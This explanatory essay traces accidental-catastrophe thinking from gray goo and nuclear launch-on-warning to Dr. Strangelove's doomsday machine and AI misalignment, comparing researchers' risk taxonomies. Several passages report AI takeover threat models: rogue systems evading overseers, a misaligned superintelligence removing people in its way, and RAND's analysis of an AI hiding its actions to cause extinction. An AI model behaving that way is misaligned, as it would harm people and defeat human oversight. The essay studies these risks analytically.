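# Catastrophe by accident: the "Oops" scenario from the Cold War to advanced AI

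## What the "Oops" scenario is and where the idea comes from

The "Oops" scenario is an informal name for one kind of accidental catastrophe, in which a technology built for a good or defensive purpose fails and causes civilization-wide harm, although nobody who built or operated it wanted this. Scholars who study such risks usually use other terms, such as accidents, accidental nuclear war or loss of control. The worry developed alongside nuclear weapons, and people have since extended it to engineered organisms, molecular-scale machines and artificial intelligence.

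An early printed use of "Oops" in this sense comes from Bill Joy's *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), an essay in *Wired*'s April issue. Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, described how tiny self-replicating machines might destroy all life on Earth. He wrote that this could follow from "a simple laboratory accident" and ended the passage with the one-word sentence "Oops."

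Nobody has shown that the expression started there, and the idea is certainly older. In a footnote, Joy cites Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle* (1963), in which an artificial form of ice freezes the oceans by accident. The physicists who built the first atomic bomb had worried for a time that it might ignite the atmosphere. The film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964) satirized a doomsday weapon meant as a deterrent.

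Joy was alarmed by the potential for self-replication in genetic engineering, nanotechnology (building things molecule by molecule) and robotics, because one machine that copies itself can become many, whereas a bomb explodes only once. Nuclear weapons had also required rare materials and large facilities, while the newer technologies might require little more than knowledge. His career trying to make software reliable had also led him to think that engineers tend to overestimate their design abilities. The Register (2000), a technology news site, called the essay a landmark and "scary stuff", and complained that sensationalists had seized on a passage Joy quoted from Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber.

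### Gray goo

Joy took his laboratory accident from Eric Drexler, an American engineer whose book *Engines of Creation* (1986) popularized the word nanotechnology. Drexler imagined an "assembler", a molecule-sized machine that builds objects by putting molecules in place. An assembler that can build almost anything from instructions can also build another assembler. If each copy does the same, their number grows exponentially.

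In a passage reproduced by English Gratis, Drexler imagines one replicator floating in a bottle of chemicals. It copies itself in 1,000 seconds, and every copy then does the same. Ten hours is 36,000 seconds, enough for 36 doublings, which would produce about 68.7 billion replicators. By his figures, the replicators would weigh a ton in less than a day and outweigh the Earth in less than two days. Drexler pointed out that the chemicals in the bottle would run out long before then.

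The bottle is the safeguard, so the danger begins with a replicator that can live without one. Drexler described artificial "plants", with leaves no more efficient than a solar cell, that would crowd out real plants and give animals nothing to eat. He also described artificial "bacteria" that could digest almost anything, drift on the wind like pollen and turn the biosphere to dust in days. They might be too small, tough and fast to stop. The result is nicknamed "gray goo". Joy explains that it need not be gray or gooey, and that the name is a reminder that something able to outcompete all life could still be less interesting than crabgrass. Robert Freitas, a nanotechnology researcher, proposed a more sober term in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy*, "global ecophagy", which means the eating of the environment.

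Nobody has to intend harm for this to happen. Drexler hoped assemblers would make cheap solar power, cure cancer and clean up pollution, and a team working on any of these goals could, in principle, accidentally let a replicator escape.

Joy mainly added a darker estimate. He thought the breakthrough to assemblers quite likely within twenty years, and he found some of Drexler's safeguards naive. One was an "active shield", a sort of immune system for the biosphere that would find and destroy dangerous replicators. Joy objected that nothing could prevent the shield from developing an autoimmune disease and attacking the biosphere itself. This is a purer case of the "Oops" scenario than gray goo, because the machine that does the damage exists only to protect. Joy's remedy was "relinquishment", giving up certain lines of research altogether.

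### Would anyone build a free-living replicator?

Four years later Drexler called gray goo, his own example, "an obsolete distraction". He and Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology published a technical paper, *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, and he presented its argument to general readers in *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004). The argument is that a factory the size of a desktop printer, with its molecular tools fixed inside, is a simpler way to make things than a swarm of machines that survive and replicate on their own, so people who want the products have no reason to do the difficult engineering that a runaway replicator would require.

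This looks sound as engineering. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a survey that Freitas wrote with the computer scientist Ralph Merkle, quotes the Center's point that gray goo would need five capabilities packed into one small device. It would have to move about, protect itself, carry its own instructions, digest whatever it met and build copies of itself from the result. A tool bolted into a factory doesn't need most of these capabilities because the factory can provide them. Combining all five by mistake would be hard, so the Center, in the quoted passage, sees no risk of accidental gray goo, though it does not rule out that someone might build it on purpose.

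Brown and Duguid (2001), in *Don't Count Society Out*, had already criticized the doubling arithmetic on different grounds. They argued that replication always depends on surroundings. An invasive seaweed, for example, has spread over the sea floor off France and California because it found a niche without predators, but it threatens other seaweeds, not people. They also recalled Thomas Malthus, the eighteenth-century economist, whose geometric law implied a population 256 times larger by 2000, whereas the actual increase was about sixfold.

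These sources are not very independent of one another. Phoenix, Drexler's co-author, was the Center's director of research. Merkle had designed molecular machines with Drexler at Xerox PARC, the Californian laboratory that Brown directed for years, and Drexler complained openly that the gray goo scare was holding back his field. Experience has not settled the question either, because Joy's twenty years ended in 2020 and nobody had built an assembler. Drexler concedes that physical law does not forbid runaway replication. He argues that nobody has a motive for it, which protects people only as long as that remains true.

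His second claim, that deliberate abuse is the greater worry, does not rule out accidents. He wrote that the chief danger lies in the consequences of what people choose to do with powerful technologies in a competitive world, and he expressly included unintended consequences. Such accidents would come from the decision to use a machine rather than from the machine itself. The incentive argument also applies only to nanotechnology. Genetic engineering starts with free-living replicators, so a microbe that escapes from a laboratory can already feed and reproduce.

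### The three parts of the scenario

Gray goo is a doubtful forecast, but it shows the structure of the "Oops" scenario well. A technology with a useful or defensive purpose fails in a way nobody wanted, and the harm is too large to correct afterwards.

Other examples in Joy's essay lack one part of the scenario. Doctors who overused antibiotics meant well and bred resistant bacteria by accident, but medicine has had decades to notice the problem and respond. Joy also remembered Frank Herbert's novel *The White Plague*, in which a molecular biologist, driven mad by the murder of his family, releases a disease as revenge. The harm is vast, but this is misuse, the deliberate use of a technology to cause harm.

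The third part causes most of the difficulty. Engineers normally learn from accidents. After an aircraft crashes, investigators find the cause, and the next aircraft is safer. This works only if someone is left to investigate and society can withstand the damage. It fails completely in an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) placed molecular machines and machine intelligence alongside nuclear holocaust as developments that might decide whether humanity has a future. An accidental catastrophe could be much less severe than an existential one and still be impossible to repair.

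Public discussion of AI catastrophe tends to focus on a culprit rather than an accident. When warnings from researchers at the AI company Anthropic reached the headlines in September 2026, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) sorted the fears into two paths, humans turning AI into a weapon and humans losing control of it. An accident can cause the second, but the article soon turns to "rogue" systems that evade their overseers and act against people. Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026) reports that many researchers see the nuclear danger as people, nations or groups using AI to wipe out their adversaries.

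Joy's essay also warns about malicious people. Brown and Duguid read him as fearing that technology would get out of control more than that malicious people would use it. The gray goo passage fits this reading, but elsewhere Joy writes of "accidents and abuses" together, and he expected the new technologies to give terrible power to "extreme individuals". Accidents are the less dramatic half of his warning. Screening out terrorists would not prevent them, because the people in control are competent and mean well.

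### Nuclear weapons: a defence that depends on minutes

Nuclear arsenals fit the pattern more closely than gray goo, and they already exist. Their declared purpose is deterrence, which means preventing an attack by threatening unbearable retaliation. The threat is credible only if a country can still hit back after the enemy's warheads have landed. Nuclear powers hide some missiles in submarines and bury others in hardened silos to preserve this ability, which strategists call second-strike capability.

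Submarines at sea are hard to find, but silos are fixed, and an enemy with enough accurate warheads might destroy many of them in a surprise attack. Both the United States and the Soviet Union therefore built early-warning systems, using satellites to detect the heat of rocket engines and radars to track objects coming over the horizon. A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between the two countries, and one launched from a submarine near the coast can arrive much sooner. In that time, operators have to judge whether the signal is real, commanders have to reach the head of state, and the head of state has to decide how to respond.

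One answer to the problem is launch on warning, a policy or option of firing missiles once sensors detect an attack and before any warhead lands. It saves the silo missiles from destruction, and to that extent it strengthens deterrence. But the decision then depends on instruments and the people who read them. If the warning is a false alarm, the "retaliation" is the first strike of the war. Ballistic missiles cannot be recalled, and the other side will see real missiles on its own screens. A government that waits for the first explosion avoids this mistake, but it may lose much of its land-based force.

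An accidental nuclear war is one that begins in this way, or through a technical fault or an unauthorized act, without a considered decision to start it. It has all three parts of the "Oops" scenario: the weapons are there to prevent war, the error benefits nobody, and no one can undo the result. A government cannot remove the danger simply by making its forces respond faster, because the speed that protects against a surprise attack also leaves less time to find out that no attack is happening.

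### Artificial intelligence: a failure of aims

An AI system may do the wrong thing even when nothing in it has malfunctioned. An AI model is a program that acquires its abilities by training on large amounts of data, whereas ordinary software follows rules that programmers wrote line by line. An AI agent is an AI model that can take actions through software tools as well as answer questions. Misalignment occurs when an AI system pursues something other than what its developers intended. It may lead to loss of control, which a United Nations scientific panel cited in Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* describes as a situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system.

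The standard illustration is a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which a superintelligent machine, one more capable than any human, is asked to make paperclips. It converts all available matter into paperclips, including people. In CNA's *How would AI kill all humans?*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh calls this the perfect execution of badly specified objectives, carried out without malice. He does not find the story likely, arguing that intelligence is not the same as power and that anyone who tried to cover the planet with factories would face planning permissions, courts and protesters.

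Researchers writing in Scientific American go further and state that none of the AI extinction scenarios they studied could happen by accident. In one scenario, an AI would have to arrange the production of a few hundred megatons of chemicals, enough to overheat the Earth, without international monitors noticing. That is too much to leak from a laboratory. But the researchers set out to examine a hypothetical "superevil" AI, and the first requirement they list for it is an objective to cause extinction. The paperclip machine has no such objective, though it would face the same physical obstacles as a malicious AI in gaining control of the factories.

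Some older reassurances are now less convincing. In 2001, Brown and Duguid doubted that intelligent machines would threaten society, partly because computers were almost as far as ever from a five-year-old's ability to learn and use language. The argument about language no longer holds. Their point about gray goo, that a replicator needs a friendly environment, still does, but the internet already provides that environment for software agents.

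## How accidents differ from malice and from structural causes

In everyday speech an accident is harm that nobody meant to cause. Writers on catastrophic risk start from the same idea but disagree about whose intentions count and how far back to look for a cause. A war that begins with an automated system's mistake therefore counts as misuse in one list of dangers and as a product of competition in another.

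### Where researchers draw the lines

In 2002 Bostrom gave the name "bangs" to sudden disasters, accidental or deliberate, that wipe out intelligent life. He tentatively ranked them by how likely he thought each was to cause extinction. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology came first and accidental misuse, or gray goo, came sixth, because an accident can be prevented by many safeguards that a terrorist would leave out. Engineers can avoid self-replication altogether, make the machines depend on a chemical that does not occur in nature, or design them so that almost any mutation stops them working.

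Bostrom warned that accidents can be hard to separate from deliberate choices. States could in principle have used nuclear technology only for reactors, which cannot destroy the planet, but they also built bombs. An arms race followed, and large arsenals on hair-trigger alert carry a significant risk of accidental war. He thought military rivalry might create a similar risk with nanotechnology. Nobody would want the resulting accident, but governments would have knowingly created the conditions for it.

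*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues, used the same contrast to point out that an AI system can get out of control without anyone misusing it, according to Krueger's *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023; "x-risk" is short for existential risk).

The split soon became the usual way to divide the subject. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, defined both categories and argued that together they left too much out. Misuse risk is the possibility that people use AI unethically, most clearly out of malice, for instance by making fake videos to disrupt politics. Accident risk is harm from AI systems that behave in unintended ways, such as a self-driving car that misreads its surroundings and crashes. Both definitions concern the last step before the harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe also wanted to look further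 back, at structural risk, which comes from the situation actors are in rather than from one person's error or malice.

Their historical example is the European railway system of 1914. On a prominent but disputed reading of the First World War, interlocking timetables meant that a government had to mobilize quickly and completely or not at all. On this reading, the railways helped turn defensive decisions and uncertainty into a general war, even though the trains ran as intended and nobody misused them.

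A danger has a structural cause if it would have stayed about the same had a single person behaved differently. If a terrorist's change of heart or an engineer's extra care would have removed most of the danger, the cause lies with that person. Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the analogy of an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what started the slide. AI could raise the risk of war without being used in any fighting. For example, if better data analysis let one country track a rival's hidden missiles and submarines, the rival might escalate early in a crisis for fear of losing its ability to retaliate.

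Later writers have moved the boundaries again. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, used four categories:

- Malicious use, which they label intentional.
- An AI race, which is structural. Competition pushes companies and armies to deploy unsafe systems although this is in nobody's interest.
- Organizational risks, which are accidental. Their models are Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, and a company that leaks a dangerous AI by mistake would belong here.
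- Rogue AIs, which they label internal, since the problem lies in controlling the system itself.

A misaligned AI, which Zwetsloot and Dafoe would count as an accident, therefore no longer counts as one. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, go further and drop accidents as a main category. They divide risks into misuse, misalignment and systemic risk, which arises when AI becomes part of complex social systems. They treat accidents, like races and corporate indifference, as a "risk amplifier" that makes all the other risks more likely and more severe. They admit that the categories overlap, and cite an analysis of more than 1,600 documented AI risks, many of which fit no single category.

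Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, use intent alone to classify events in which AI leads to the death of all or almost all humans. They ask whether there was an intent to kill and, if so, whether it belonged to a state, an institution, an individual or the AI. An attack aimed at a few people that kills nearly everyone still counts as intentional, a rule they take from homicide law. Martin, in *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, classifies catastrophes by who makes the decisions. Those that follow mainly from human decisions are misuse, and a takeover by a misaligned AI is an accident.

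Different authors put similar catastrophes in different categories. Suppose two countries give drones the power to defend their borders, and the drones respond to each other's moves until a small violation becomes a world war. Critch and Tsimerman describe almost exactly this scenario and class it as intentional killing by states. Martin puts unintended escalation under misuse. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss accidents that spiral out of control in automated warfare as part of the AI race. Anyone comparing estimates of "accident risk" from different authors therefore has to check which scenarios each estimate includes.

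### Three questions behind one word

Much of the disagreement is easier to follow if we ask separately what a technology's builder wanted, what the person who set off the disaster wanted, and whether people could have foreseen the harm. The answers can differ within a single event.

| Case | Did the builder want this harm? | Did the person who set it off want it? | Could people have foreseen it? |
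|---|---|---|---|
| A rogue officer orders an attack | No | Yes | Yes |
| A burnt-out component causes a false alarm | No | Nobody set it off | In general, but not when or where |
| A microbe leaks from a medical laboratory | No | No | In general |
| A company launches a product recklessly | No | No, but managers accepted the risk | Yes |
| An AI pursues a badly stated goal | No | No | The type of failure, though perhaps not its form |

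The rogue officer is hard to classify. A war he starts is an accidental nuclear war in the usual sense, because no government made a considered decision to fight it. But he operates the weapons and wants them to kill, so the war is not an accidental catastrophe in the strict sense of harm that no builder or operator wanted. To those trying to prevent the attack, he is a malicious insider, and background checks and locks on the weapons are sensible precautions.

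Neither would address the burnt-out component, which is as close to a pure accident as one can get. But engineers know that parts burn out, so the foreseeable mistake was approving a design that let one failed part bring a country close to war.

Foreseeability can also change with time. Bostrom describes Australian researchers who set out to make a contraceptive virus for controlling mice. They accidentally produced a modified mousepox virus that killed all unvaccinated mice and half of the vaccinated ones. The virus does not affect humans, but scientists suspected that a similar change would make smallpox deadlier. Once the researchers published the result, anyone who repeated the work would know what to expect, and someone with worse motives could read the same paper.

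One well-documented, small-scale case of recklessness occurred in early 2018, when one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a person. Commentators at first blamed the car's vision system, but Zwetsloot and Dafoe report that later investigations found the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than competitors' cars, and because they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit. Nobody at Uber wanted a death, so it was an accident, but it resulted from negligence that had a structural cause.

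A machine can work perfectly and still cause an accident if its goal is badly stated. In Bostrom's 2002 example, someone asks a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. Developers have had such warnings for more than twenty years, so they could hardly claim that nobody had foreseen this kind of accident. The machine itself might also have intentions. If it works out that people are in its way and decides to remove them, it intends the killing, even though its builder and user do not.

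### What changes when nobody wants the harm

Threats work on people who weigh the consequences of their actions. A government can threaten a hostile state with retaliation or a terrorist with prison, but threats cannot prevent a technical fault such as a short circuit. They also cannot deter an officer who believes a false alarm is a real attack, because he thinks he is doing his duty.

Penalties can still make people more careful beforehand. Zwetsloot and Dafoe note that countries often reduce this kind of danger at home through regulation and legal liability, but that no comparable authority exists between countries. Liability is also weaker when the possible damage is very large, because it normally takes effect after the harm, and no court would remain to hear a claim after an existential catastrophe. A useful penalty would have to apply to the risky conduct before anything had gone wrong.

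Screening for dangerous people can miss those who would cause a catastrophe by accident. Torres (2016), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, distinguishes "agents of terror" from "agents of error". Few people want to end the world, and even most terrorists have goals that require it to survive. The Irish Republican Army, for example, could not have reclaimed Northern Ireland by destroying global society. Error requires no motive, so any competent, decent person with access to the technology could cause a catastrophe.

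Torres illustrates this with an imaginary doomsday button. Out of 10 billion people, 500 can press it, and each has a 1 percent chance per decade of doing so by accident. The chance that all 500 avoid it is 0.99 to the 500th power, which is less than 1 percent, so civilization would have about a 99 percent chance of collapsing within the decade. At the same error rate, 69 people would make collapse more likely than not. To lower the total risk from all 500 to 1 percent per decade, each person's chance of pressing the button by accident would have to fall to about 1 in 50,000.

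The 1 percent is invented, and the calculation assumes that the slips are independent and that one press is enough. If the same 500 people instead work in 250 pairs, and both members of a pair have to slip within the decade, the total risk falls from 99 percent to about 2.5 percent. But this improvement disappears if both partners are looking at the same false alarm, since they will then tend to make the same mistake.

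Improving people's character would not solve the problem of accidental catastrophe. Torres compares a peaceful world in which almost everyone has access to a world-destroying weapon with a world of psychopaths that has only one such weapon, which a quarter of them can access. The peaceful world is safer from malice but may be no safer from mistakes, because Torres sees no apparent connection between moral character and avoiding errors, and it has far more weapons that could be set off accidentally.

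### Does the word "accident" excuse negligence?

Krueger thinks sorting AI risks into accidents and misuse is harmful. He believes most existential risk from AI is structural, like climate change. He expects companies to deploy AI recklessly and ignore the costs to everyone else, which he considers the default for any unregulated technology of this kind. Calling the result an accident absolves people who should have known better, some of whom almost certainly did. "Misuse" is also misleading because it suggests a villain, and almost nobody wants to destroy the world. Krueger instead expects the risk to come from somewhat selfish people who will accept some danger to humanity in return for a large personal benefit.

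Several people who replied to Krueger did not think that calling something an accident excused anyone. Rohin Shah mentioned the Boeing 737 MAX, whose crashes people call accidents while blaming Boeing for them. Steven Byrnes pointed to the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. President Carter's commission of inquiry had "accident" in its name, and its report assigned plenty of blame. Shah thought that "structural" was more likely to let people off, because it suggests that no particular person or company did wrong. Krueger accepted this as a good point. He worried that talk of accidents leads people to think developers only need to be more careful, when their incentives will keep pushing them to be less careful.

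Byrnes also had a practical reason for keeping the distinction. Newcomers who hear that AI might kill everyone tend to assume that somebody will order it to, even after he has repeatedly told them otherwise. He needed a word for a disaster that the people who switched the system on did not want. The proposed replacements also have drawbacks. Rob Bensinger remarked that a researcher who does not feel reckless may hear a warning about "recklessness" and conclude that it concerns someone else.

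Krueger and Byrnes ended up agreeing more than the title of Krueger's post suggests. Krueger said he mainly objected to treating accident and misuse as the only two possibilities, and Byrnes agreed that this was a mistake. If two countries each used AI to win a war and together killed everyone in the crossfire, Byrnes would call it neither an accident nor misuse.

Krueger's critics have the better case about the word itself, since people plainly do assign blame for aircraft and reactor accidents. But he is right that the label can mislead investigators. Someone who treated the Uber crash as a purely technical accident might have ordered a better vision system without addressing the pressures that led engineers to disable a working brake. It seems best to reserve "accident" for harm that nobody wanted, and to treat blame and incentives as separate questions.

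### Would extinction need intent?

There is a more fundamental objection to worrying about accidents, at least where extinction is concerned. Its steps are these:

1. An accident has no adversary. Nothing in it notices how people protect themselves and finds a way around their defences.
2. Humans are so numerous, adaptable and widely spread that some of them would survive the first blow.
3. Since nothing is pursuing the survivors, they can isolate themselves, move, repair the damage and rebuild.
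4. Extinction would therefore require someone or something that sets out to finish the job.

The most detailed support comes from a 2025 study at the RAND Corporation, an American research organization known for its Cold War work on nuclear strategy. Michael Vermeer, the scientist who proposed the study, also wrote Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, which drew on it to claim that none of the scenarios could happen by accident. Vermeer worked with an engineer and a mathematician. They started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and then tried to prove it wrong. They asked only whether an AI could succeed in killing everyone, not whether it would try, and they did not count the collapse of society as extinction.

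Vermeer's team expected some people to survive the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads. There are too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs.

Disease was more dangerous. A pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. A combination of pathogens could probably kill close to 100 percent, but some communities would cut themselves off, and an AI would have to infect them or kill them in some other way. Ordinary global warming would leave some places habitable, even if only near the poles. Making the whole planet uninhabitable would require secretly producing huge amounts of much stronger greenhouse gases.

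Vermeer's team concluded that extinction would be extremely hard to bring about, though not impossible. The AI would need to have extinction as its objective, control the relevant physical systems, persuade people to help it, hide what it was doing, and keep running without humans. It would have to run without them because society would collapse long before the last survivors died, and somebody would have to carry out the remaining steps. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) reports that AI is currently unlikely to wipe out humanity on its own, but could do considerable damage if people programmed it to and gave it enough access and decision-making power.

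This is good evidence that a single catastrophe, however large, would probably leave survivors, but weaker evidence that they would recover. Bostrom argued in 2002 that the climatic effects of a large nuclear war were poorly understood, and that it was unclear whether people reduced to stone-age conditions would be harder to wipe out than other animals. Vermeer writes only that survivors would have the potential to rebuild.

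The step from "extinction needs intent" to "extinction cannot be an accident" has a larger gap, because the intent need not be human. Vermeer himself thinks it plausible that someone could create an AI with all four capabilities, "perhaps even unintentionally". That AI would pursue extinction even though nobody who built or operated it wanted this. The killing would be intentional under Critch and Tsimerman's definition and an accident under Martin's. Survivors would also face an adaptive opponent, which accidents supposedly lack. The discussion around Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* includes the point that an AI would not need to hurry, because humans would probably not regain control once they had lost it.

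Another reply is that a self-sustaining process can continue after the initial damage without any intent behind it. Gray goo would be a clear example, but no one knows how to make it. It would spread to an isolated village as weeds do, because it could live on what was there.

Real pathogens also copy themselves without any purpose, but unlike the imaginary replicators, they are limited by their need for hosts. A virus that kills everyone within reach leaves nobody to carry it to the next island. The RAND result therefore counts against extinction by laboratory leak, even for a very lethal virus, although billions might still die. Bostrom also lists a speculative physics disaster, a bubble of altered space expanding at the speed of light, which would leave no survivors to respond. He considered it impossible on the best current theories, so the example shows only that extinction without intent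 involves no contradiction.

The most interesting candidate is an economy imagined by Critch and Tsimerman, in which AI takes over business correspondence by 2026 and humanoid robots become common from 2027. Robots are pleasant company, people begin to ask whether they are sentient, and some countries give them legal rights. By 2030 robots do almost all paid work and are the main customers as well as the main producers. Humans are a minority of voters and have little money. In one region after another, covering farmland with solar panels pays better than growing food, and pollution that would poison people does not harm machines. Most of the remaining humans starve or die from other side effects, although no one set out to kill them.

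Here the third step of the objection fails because the survivors no longer have the money, votes or force to change anything. They have years of warning, and they see what is happening and protest, but they cannot stop it. The economy also behaves a little like an adversary, since a business that cannot buy land in one place will look for it in another.

The story is weak as a forecast. It squeezes enormous changes into a few years and requires governments in many countries to hand over political power when they could refuse at any stage. It also involves some intent, because the machines kill violent protesters "as pests", but those killings are a small part of the total, and the starvation would go on without them. The story still makes a reasonable case that a persistent process could cause extinction without an enemy that keeps trying to cause it. Neither Critch and Tsimerman's scenario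 nor the RAND study measures how likely such a process is, so that remains a matter of judgment.

The objection matters less for nuclear weapons than it first appears. Vermeer's team expected people to survive a war fought with every warhead on Earth, but still called it cataclysmic. Such a war could destroy civilization without killing everyone, and a false alarm could be enough to start it.

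## The doomsday machine in Dr. Strangelove and in nuclear strategy

A false alarm starts a war only if a person or a machine fires in response. During the Cold War, strategists argued about how automatic that response should be. Automation makes retaliation more certain, which should discourage an attack, but it also removes the last chance to notice a mistake. Herman Kahn, a physicist and nuclear strategist at RAND, described an extreme version in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960): a doomsday machine that automatically destroys humanity if anyone attacks its owner. Four years later, Stanley Kubrick put one in his film *Dr. Strangelove*.

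### Kahn's three machines

Kahn divided deterrence into three types. Type I deters a direct attack on the United States, Type II deters severe aggression against somebody else, and Type III deters smaller provocations. He tested the logic of each with imaginary devices, in a passage that Air Force Magazine reprinted as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014).

Kahn's hypothetical Doomsday Machine would cost perhaps $10 billion and sit thousands of feet underground, connected by computer to hundreds of sensors across the United States. If five nuclear bombs exploded over the country, the machine would destroy all human life. A Soviet leader who ordered an attack would be killing himself and his whole population, and no American would need the nerve to retaliate. Kahn wrote that, "barring such things as coding errors", the machine would seem to be the ideal Type I deterrent. He noted only in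 a parenthesis that coding errors were an important technical consideration.

The Doomsday-in-a-Hurry Machine extends the threat to lesser offences. The United States would publish a criminal code for the Soviet Union, give the computer enough information to follow world affairs, and announce that any violation will end the world. Kahn expected the Soviets to rush to build their own machine and publish their own code. The two codes would almost certainly clash. The first paragraph of each would probably forbid the other side from building a doomsday machine, so switching on the second machine could set off the first.

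Under the less extreme Homicide Pact Machine, the two countries automatically destroy each other if Type I deterrence fails. Kahn remarked that policy-makers would rather be killed by the other side than by their own equipment. He thought the idea was dangerous because some people no longer found it bizarre.

Herman Kahn thought a deterrent should be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, not prone to accidents, and controllable. A paper from the Hudson Institute, the research organization he helped found in 1961, traces this list to his book. The Doomsday Machine does well on the first four criteria but fails on control. Its resistance to accidents depends on its sensors and code.

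Kahn rejected the machine mainly because it could fail in this way. He granted that it might give deterrence its best chance of working, but said that "one must still examine the consequences of a failure." A failure would kill too many people, too automatically, with no chance for anyone to intervene. He also objected to replacing the computer with a switch controlled by political leaders, since he doubted that the United States or NATO would spend billions to give a few individuals the power of life and death over the world.

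Kahn also argued that nobody would want to build a doomsday machine. Many people would regard its construction as the most provocative act short of an attack, and the superpowers had too much to lose. He had once worried that some colonel would write a formal requirement for the device, but everyone he consulted found it unacceptable. This argument is weaker than his argument about control because, like Drexler's case against gray goo, it depends on motives, and a government that feared for its survival might think differently.

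### Three stories about an unwanted war

Daniel Ellsberg, who worked with Kahn at RAND, writes in a book extract published by the Chicago broadcaster WTTW that Kubrick borrowed the machine's name and concept from Kahn and had discussed it with him. The film's plot came from *Red Alert* (1958), a thriller that Peter George wrote under the name Peter Bryant. The political science professors Eugene Burdick and Harvey Wheeler told a similar story, with a different cause of disaster, in *Fail-Safe* (1962).

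| Work | What starts the attack | Why it continues | What the other side does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Red Alert* | An American general sends bombers without authority | He has arranged the attack so that his superiors struggle to recall it | The Soviet government bargains with Washington | The world comes close to general war |
| *Fail-Safe* | A blown electrical part sends a false "go" signal | Six bombers fly on beyond recall | The Soviet leader accepts the destruction of New York in return for Moscow | Two cities are lost, but there is no general war |
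| *Dr. Strangelove* | A deranged American general sends bombers without authority | One damaged bomber cannot receive the recall code | A secret machine responds automatically | The Earth's surface becomes uninhabitable |

The general in *Red Alert* believes that war is inevitable and that his country will fight it on terrible terms unless he forces it to move first, so he is not simply mad. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling judged the book more thoughtful than any nonfiction then available on how a war might start. He most admired the ending, because the two governments keep bargaining after the attack has begun. Leaders in *Fail-Safe* can also still limit the damage, although the American president does so by ordering the destruction of one of his own cities.

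In *Dr. Strangelove*, as in *Fail-Safe*, the leaders talk, and both want to stop the attack. General Jack D. Ripper has sent a wing of bombers against the Soviet Union. Most of them turn back or are lost, but one gets through and drops a hydrogen bomb. Because both governments understand what has happened, they might have survived this, as they survive worse in *Fail-Safe*. But the Soviet doomsday machine responds automatically and makes one explosion fatal to everyone. The machine would not have gone off if Ripper had followed his orders, so the catastrophe requires both an unauthorized attack and an automatic response to it.

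The machine's response has to be automatic, because the Soviet premier knows that the attack is a mistake and has no reason to end the world over it. It also has to be irrevocable, or he could switch the machine off after the president's telephone call. In the film, any attempt to disarm the machine sets it off.

The machine also has to be secret for the catastrophe to happen. The premier had meant to announce it a few days later. If Washington had known about it, the government would have had an overwhelming reason to make sure no single general could send bombers. Ripper's plan would have made no sense either, since he expected his government to follow his attack with a full one and win. Dr. Strangelove, the president's scientific adviser, points out that a doomsday machine is useless if nobody knows it exists. The Soviets have taken on the full danger of an accident without gaining any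 deterrence.

Kubrick's machine is also more sensitive than Kahn's. Ellsberg describes a single explosion as enough to trigger it, whereas Kahn's example required five. The higher threshold protects against an isolated accident, such as one aircraft dropping one bomb, but Kahn's machine would still have gone off if five of Ripper's bombers had reached their targets.

### Was accidental war inevitable?

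Burdick and Wheeler wrote in their novel's preface that the accident might not happen in the way they described, but that "the laws of probability assure us that ultimately it will occur." Time reported that the book had sold 280,000 copies and called it cruel for playing on people's fears. It objected mainly that Burdick and Wheeler had reversed the real fail-safe procedure. An American bomber that reached its fail-safe point had to turn back unless its pilot received a positive order to go on, so a breakdown in communications would bring the aircraft home. Strategic Air Command, which operated the bombers, had no "fail-safe machine" with a part that could blow, and no black box in the cockpit that could give the order.

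Sidney Hook, a philosopher at New York University, made the best-known attack on the novel *Fail-Safe* in a review that he expanded into *The Fail-Safe Fallacy* (1963). He called the book "intellectually scandalous" and said that it exaggerated the risks of defending freedom so much that it hid a greater danger to the free world. In the *New York Review of Books* in March 1964, Hook's colleague Kenneth Stern said that Hook wanted to correct the belief that a bomber could start a war because there was no safeguard to prevent it, when in fact there was one. Robert Brustein, a drama critic, replied that such a trivial piece of fiction did not deserve a rebuttal. Hook (1964) answered that *Fail-Safe* had been presented as true, and that he was attacking its claim that accidental war is inescapable.

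Hook was right that probability alone does not make accidental war inescapable. As with Torres's doomsday button, even a small risk becomes a near-certainty if people take it often enough and it never shrinks. But at 0.01 percent a year, an accidental war would become more likely than not only after about 6,900 years, so "ultimately" could mean thousands of years. If people keep making the system safer, war may never become likely. A risk that starts at 1 percent and halves each year adds up to less than 2 percent over all future time. Burdick and Wheeler needed to show that the risk would never fall far enough, and they believed that growing complexity was raising it. That may have been true, but the laws of probability do not establish it.

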